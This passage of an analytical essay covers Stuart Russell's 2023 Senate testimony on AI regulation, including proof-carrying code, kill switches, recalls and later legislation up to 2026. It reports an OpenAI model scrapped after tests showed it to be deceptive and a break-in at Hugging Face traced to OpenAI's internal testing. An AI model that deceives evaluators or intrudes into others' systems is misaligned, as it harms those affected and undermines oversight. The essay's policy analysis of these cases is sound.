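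At first the machine might only check for a digital signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do, but someone would still have to decide who is authorised. In the final version, which Russell preferred, each program would carry a mathematical proof of its own safety, so no licensing authority would be necessary. The computer scientist George Necula had described such "proof-carrying code" in 1997. The method is practical because the developer has to find the proof, while the user's computer only has to check it, which is usually much easier.

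Russell called the switch "a huge lift". Billions of existing machines would still run any software, so the protection would arrive slowly. In the 2026 webinar he said the hardware designers and security experts he had consulted were "reasonably optimistic".

### What a proof can cover

Russell wants proofs because testing cannot confirm failure rates as low as the ones he wants. He told the senators that nuclear regulators had once accepted designs with one major core accident in 10,000 years, then demanded one in a million years, and now one in 10 million. Engineers can't observe a reactor for that long, so they calculate the rate from their understanding of the materials and the design. Russell said that the corresponding understanding of AI was in its infancy.

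He listed four lines of research that might supply it. The first is to develop systems that learn what people want. The second is to confine a system to provably sound forms of reasoning, so that it cannot deceive anyone or give a wrong answer. The third is to build systems from well-understood parts, so that engineers can derive the behaviour of the whole. The fourth is formal verification, an established field that had little contact with AI, in which researchers prove that software meets a specification.

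AI may make proofs much easier to write, but a proof covers only what people have managed to specify. A mathematician can at least begin to formalise "This program never copies itself to another machine", because it is a statement about code. Whether a sentence defames someone depends on facts about that person, and whether an answer helps a terrorist depends on what the terrorist already knows. A proof that an AI system will never cause serious harm would need a formal definition of harm, and anyone who tried to write one would face the King Midas problem again.

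Russell acknowledged in a footnote that even assistance games, his own approach, in which a machine has to learn people's preferences, were far from developed enough to serve as a required template. Asked in January 2026 what rules he would impose on companies building AGI, he said that they must prove it is safe and benefits people, but that it is hard to say exactly what "safe" means for AI, according to Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026). His narrower prohibitions avoid some of this difficulty, which is a good reason to prefer them to a general duty to be safe.

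### Where the witnesses differed

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness to name one or two things Congress should do right away. Their answers and other remarks show three sets of priorities.

| | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to Hawley | Testing and auditing | As much spending on safety as on capabilities | An agency, and removal of systems that break the rules |
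| New agency | Neutral, if tests came quickly | In favour | In favour |
| Other priorities | Securing chips and models | Licences, and research on defences against rogue AI | Mathematical guarantees and hardware checks |

Amodei and Russell both compared AI to aircraft but drew different lessons. Amodei wanted tests that regulators could improve as they learned what makes a model dangerous, with the tests in place by 2025 or 2026. Russell supported testing but doubted it could ever be enough. Amodei's plan was easier to put into law in 2023 because companies already ran such tests. It also suited his company, which had models to sell and expected them to pass, though that doesn't make the plan wrong.

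Bengio was the most interested in what happens when rules fail. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but he did not explain the figure aloud. He thought people who ignore the law would remain a danger, so he wanted secure, non-profit laboratories to develop defences. There would be several, in different countries, in case one of their governments ceased to be democratic.

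### Certification first

Russell's July proposals were ambiguous about whether the rules would be enforced before or after a system's release. He wrote that a regulated product must meet safety criteria "before it can be deployed or sold", which describes approval in advance. But the enforcement he described, and the only kind he mentioned in his opening remarks, was removing a system after it had misbehaved. Removal can deal with a chatbot that defames people, but it may come too late for a system that has copied itself around the internet.

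In a December 2023 statement, Russell settled on "one basic principle", that developers must demonstrate a system's safety to regulators before releasing it. He asked for proofs that systems would not cross certain "red lines" and kept removal from the market as a backstop. The World Economic Forum (2025) later described ways to implement advance approval, including registration, licensing and certification. It also noted doubts about whether companies could comply and whether existing enforcement was adequate.

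By 2026 Russell was president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024, whose priorities included red lines, with proof of compliance required before release. He had also become more supportive of liability. In the January webinar he said that companies which had to pay for harm would need insurance, and that insurers would demand safety measures. His example was Boeing's 737 Max, which he said had bypassed proper certification. By his account, its two crashes killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion. Liability would spare Congress from having to define safety in advance, but it would be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

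The disagreement with Amodei became public in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He compared this to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes drivers slow down without stopping the race. Russell rejected the idea in the *Guardian*. According to InternetUA's summary of his article, he argued that a new aircraft enters service once it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He likened pacing to a Boeing that launched a new plane every year and merely hoped to finish the tests in time.

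He also wrote that the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems should be about one in 100 million a year. Some company heads put the danger at one in ten or one in five. His threshold is ten times stricter than the nuclear standard he had described to the Senate. It is defensible as a statement of how much risk the public should accept, but it is hard to use as a test for a certificate because, as he admitted in 2023, nobody knows how to calculate the risk for a given model.

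Russell and Amodei are closer than the argument suggests. Russell noticed that Amodei's essay also called for models to have safety certificates once they reached certain capabilities, which is much the same as the red lines approach. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* legislation that would let the government block risky training, along with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. They still disagree about what should happen if the wait ends and nobody can show that the next model is safe. Russell would keep it off the market until someone could.

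Russell does not expect companies to accept this on their own. In an interview in Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he interpreted the chief executives' talk of stopping as "signaling to the government" that it should step in. One of them had told him that the government would not do so before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster was the best case.

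## What senators and governments did with the advice

Blumenthal began his questions with Russell's story about Lord Rutherford dismissing atomic power. Russell had meant it as a warning, but Blumenthal drew a more hopeful lesson. He said people had gone on to build the bomb and land on the moon, so "we know how to do big things", and controlling AI was another. He also likened Russell's analogy of an email from aliens to "a siren blaring".

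Senators took up Russell's images more readily than his reasoning. In the second round of questions, Blumenthal said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei's estimate of two to three years had been for AI that could help people carry out biological attacks, not superhuman AI. Bengio answered that superhuman AI might take a couple of decades. Russell had written that nobody could predict when the missing breakthroughs would come, but he spoke last and did not challenge Blumenthal's remark.

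Russell's kill switch proposal was received favorably but not scrutinized. Blumenthal credited him with the idea, then mentioned Microsoft's "safety brakes" and asked whether a law should require them. Amodei said yes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, nobody asked Russell what should trigger the switch or how a company would prove that it reached every copy.

Hawley raised other concerns, which Russell's statement barely addressed. He got Amodei to confirm that Google had invested roughly $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%, and asked whether Anthropic told its model "not to help massive companies make a profit". Later he read out the wages, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, of Kenyan workers who had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT.

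Hawley also asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of AI chips. Russell passed on what he had learned from a colleague, the China scholar Orville Schell, and said that if China invaded the next day, the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble". When Blumenthal asked about foreign competitors, Russell, who had been in China a month earlier, said that Americans had slightly overstated the threat and that Chinese companies were mostly building inferior copies, an assessment that no longer holds.

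Klobuchar asked what Congress could do about faked videos of politicians, beyond requiring a small label at the end. Russell said Congress had made credit card companies print their interest rates and fees in large type instead of hiding them in 14 pages of small print. Klobuchar replied that "you can't really compare a credit card" to a false report of a nuclear explosion. Russell had a sensible point, that the law can require a label nobody could miss, such as a red frame around the whole image. But she was worried about the harm a fake might do, and his example was about consumer lending. Russell's case for regulation relies heavily on such comparisons, and this was the only one a senator openly rejected.

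Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked how musicians would make a living once AI could imitate them. Russell said he was not really an expert on copyright and recommended his Berkeley colleague Pam Samuelson as a witness for a future hearing. This was the closest he came to acting as Pielke's honest broker, although he still offered a view about plagiarised melodies. When Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, he said no twice.

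When Hawley asked for one or two recommendations at the end of the hearing, Russell chose an agency and the removal of systems that break the rules, leaving out the kill switch and the right to know. Blumenthal kept the record open for written questions, which would have been the natural place to test the details of his proposals, but the published record contains none. By contrast, the record of the subcommittee's next AI hearing includes written answers from all three of its witnesses.

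### The reception, and a doubtful figure

People who already worried about extinction were pleased, and some were surprised at how much time the senators had given the subject. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended the "substantive discussion of existential risks" in its summary, *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). The summary consisted mostly of quotations about global security and mentioned privacy, misinformation and jobs in one sentence. It quoted Russell on Turing's warning and on his proposals for recalls and an agency, but not on his proposal for a kill switch.

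Critics had already objected to this emphasis in March, when an open letter that Russell signed called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, replied that dangerous godlike AI was "hype" that companies used to attract attention and capital. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). The objection applies more to the advocates' summary than to the hearing, where senators spent nearly all of their first round on elections, corporate ownership, scams, privacy and copyright, and Hawley himself raised the labour issue.

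FedScoop, a trade publication about government technology, led its story with Russell's remark that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. Russell gave a different figure in his written statement. He quoted Hogarth as saying that eight organisations had raised $20 billion "in [the first three months of] 2023", and again called this about ten times the foundation's budget for the same period.

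The written figure of $20 billion a quarter is about $6.7 billion a month, so the spoken figure was about 50% higher. The comparison with the foundation's budget still roughly holds. Over a year, the written figure comes to about eight times that budget, which was a little under $10 billion, and the spoken figure to about twelve times.

Russell added the words in brackets. Hogarth wrote only that the organisations had raised the money "cumulatively in 2023". Hogarth's essay appeared on 13 April, so Russell's reading is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a monthly rate. Press reports put Microsoft's January investment in OpenAI alone at $10 billion, spread over several years. Russell repeated the $20 billion figure in December, with the same insertion.

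Russell's argument that the threat of recall would push companies to spend their own money on safety did not depend on the exact number. Blumenthal called the point about money "very important" and concluded that the government had an obligation to invest in safety. Russell also wanted public money for research, but his point had been about companies' spending.

### From a framework to a bill

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework for AI and held a hearing about it on the 12th. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, he said the framework would license companies doing high-risk AI development, create an independent oversight body, require transparency about AI models and give researchers access to data. It would also make companies liable for harm and protect national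 security.

Most of this was on the list he had read out in July before Russell spoke. Of the two proposals that might have shown Russell's influence, the recall is missing from the framework and the shutdown mechanism appears in altered form. Russell had wanted a way to shut down a system that was copying itself. The framework calls for "safety brakes," Microsoft's phrase, in high-risk uses of AI. It defines them as notice that a machine is making a decision and a right to have a person review it.

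Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the September hearing that the framework was a strong step in the right direction. He supported licences and an independent agency, and compared a safety brake to the circuit breaker in a house. His examples were AI systems running the electrical grid, the water supply or all the self-driving cars on the roads. Because a power station stays in one place, a company can install that sort of brake without solving the problem Russell was worried about.

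William Dally, chief scientist at the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with Russell more directly. He called uncontrollable AGI "science fiction, not reality", because people would always decide how much power to give a machine. He also said that no nation or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Russell's plan for computers that refuse to run unsafe programs assumed the opposite, that very few firms can make advanced chips. Nvidia sold the leading chips, so Dally had relevant expertise but also a strong commercial reason to take this position.

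The year ended without a law. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill denying AI companies Section 230 protection by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, which was enough to stop the bill under that procedure. The same month Russell submitted his statement to the Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", one of a series of private meetings that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had organised. Russell concentrated on proof of safety before release and referred readers to his July testimony for the other proposals. In its May 2024 roadmap, Schumer's group asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development and left most of the rule-making to committees.

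Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a Department of Energy programme to test the largest models for risks including loss of control. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill comes closer to Russell's principle than their earlier framework did, because the duty would apply before release, but it would not require models to pass the tests. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent rules. The bill has not become law.

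States moved faster than Congress. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Russell publicly supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It was the closest Russell's proposed kill switch came to becoming American law. In 2025 California enacted a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. Both laws require the reporting that Russell had said must come before recalls, but neither provides for recalls.

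### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Russell's proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal AI agency | None; companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House |
| Licences and a register | No federal scheme |
| Right to know one is dealing with a machine | A legal duty in the EU; no general federal law in the United States |
| Ban on algorithms that can decide to kill | Governments have agreed to draft rules on weapons, which may not be binding |
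| Kill switch | No federal duty; vetoed in California |
| Recall | The EU can order it for general-purpose models; no general American power |
| Proof of safety before release | Not required in the United States or the EU |
| Hardware that rejects unsafe programs | Not required in the United States or the EU |
| International coordinating body | None with power over AI companies |

The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Russell may well have influenced the Act, but he began advising on it years before he spoke to the Senate.

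American policy has stayed voluntary. In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The arrangement resembles Amodei's 2023 request for testing and auditing more than anything Russell proposed, but it lacks the legal force both men wanted.

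Amodei has since asked for more, with proposals in November 2026 that include mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and the power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". Blumenthal had also raised the fear of capture in 2023, but as a reason to let people sue AI companies in addition to regulating them.

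Governments meeting at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will bind them. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement. The decision came after 13 years of talks, about ten of them before Russell testified, so the hearing can't have contributed much to it.

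### Two near-recalls and a break-in

Two events in 2026 looked a little like the recall Russell had described. In June, Anthropic reportedly took models offline after the US government imposed export controls. If so, a government measure led a company to withdraw a working product, which had seemed unlikely in 2023. But export controls restrict who may obtain a technology, whether or not it has broken a safety rule, and a company can comply without showing that its model will behave better in future.

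OpenAI had a good reason to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, which tests had shown to be deceptive, but the decision should not have been the company's alone. OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and gave up the model before release. No regulator ordered it to, and none could have stopped it from releasing the model. The case fits the hope Amodei expressed at the hearing that tests would catch dangerous models early. It gives little support to Russell's view that companies need the threat of bankruptcy, since OpenAI acted without that threat, but one good decision is little evidence of what a company would do with more money at stake.

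A third event fits Russell's list of unacceptable behaviours better than the other two. In July there was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI traced it to its own internal testing. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion, and told the police, days before OpenAI made the connection. Russell had named breaking into other computers as grounds for both using the kill switch and removing a system from the market. Neither measure would have worked well here, because a company cannot recall a system it has not released, and it will not use a kill switch if it doesn't know that its own tests have caused a break-in.

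According to Fortune, the incident seems to have alarmed people inside and outside the laboratories, which now wanted government-backed rules that would bind every company at once. Russell had asked for binding rules three years earlier, but the break-in may have done more than his testimony to make companies want them.

### Did the testimony cause any of this?

Political scientists know more about who gets to testify than about what effect testimony has. The largest study, *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022), covers 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorts their 755,540 witnesses into 18 types. A quarter came from government departments and agencies, and about 8% from universities and think tanks. The study also uses House transcripts to measure the proportion of witnesses' words associated with analysis, such as those common in statements that seek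 information. The proportion was highest for officials and researchers and lowest for ordinary citizens and religious groups.

Ban and colleagues then compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings without one. Committees invited relatively more researchers, officials and corporations when there was no bill, and relatively more trade unions and trade associations when there was one. Ban and colleagues argue that chairs need to learn about an issue before the committee takes a position, and need to know who will support a bill once they have one.

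The July panel of two professors and a chief executive is what one would expect at the first stage, but the explanation fits less well because Blumenthal had already made up his mind about an agency. In *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), an article about their later book, the same political scientists write that legislators "strategically choose" witnesses who suit their goals. This makes influence hard to identify, because if a senator invites a professor who already agrees with them, a bill that matches the professor's testimony may show only that prior agreement.

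Proposals that Blumenthal did not already hold are therefore a better test of Russell's influence, and there Russell did poorly. The recall disappeared from the framework, and the kill switch survived only as a phrase of Microsoft's. He may still have made Blumenthal more confident, or helped to put loss of control into the 2025 bill, which the May hearing alone might not have done. Ban and colleagues cite earlier research in which information from hearings did change the content of bills, but their own study does not test this because it measures only who is invited.

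How senators treat experts may matter too. *Scientists in Congress*, a later conference paper by Ban and colleagues, reports that members of both parties grandstand more when they question researchers, especially on polarised issues. Republicans do it more than Democrats and engage less with the analysis, particularly when the witness comes from a university. The July hearing only partly fits this pattern. Hawley, a Republican, made the longest speeches, but he aimed most of them at Amodei, who came from a company rather than a university. Hawley also asked the most practical question of the afternoon.

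AI was not yet a party issue in 2023, which probably helped. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) compared hearings on abortion with hearings on genetically modified crops. Democratic members did the most arguing in the abortion hearings, while witnesses did the most in the crop hearings. This suggests that legislators listen more when the subject is technical, though two subjects are weak evidence for a general rule. Klobuchar warned in July that without early action the senators "could decay into not just partisanship but inaction".

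Congress is also short of people who can follow up on expert testimony. Its Office of Technology Assessment helped committees find the right experts and sort out their competing claims until a new Republican majority in the House abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues found that after it closed, the two House committees that had relied on it most saw their share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fall by at least 24% relative to other committees. Blumenthal's subcommittee had no such office to ask how a recall would work.
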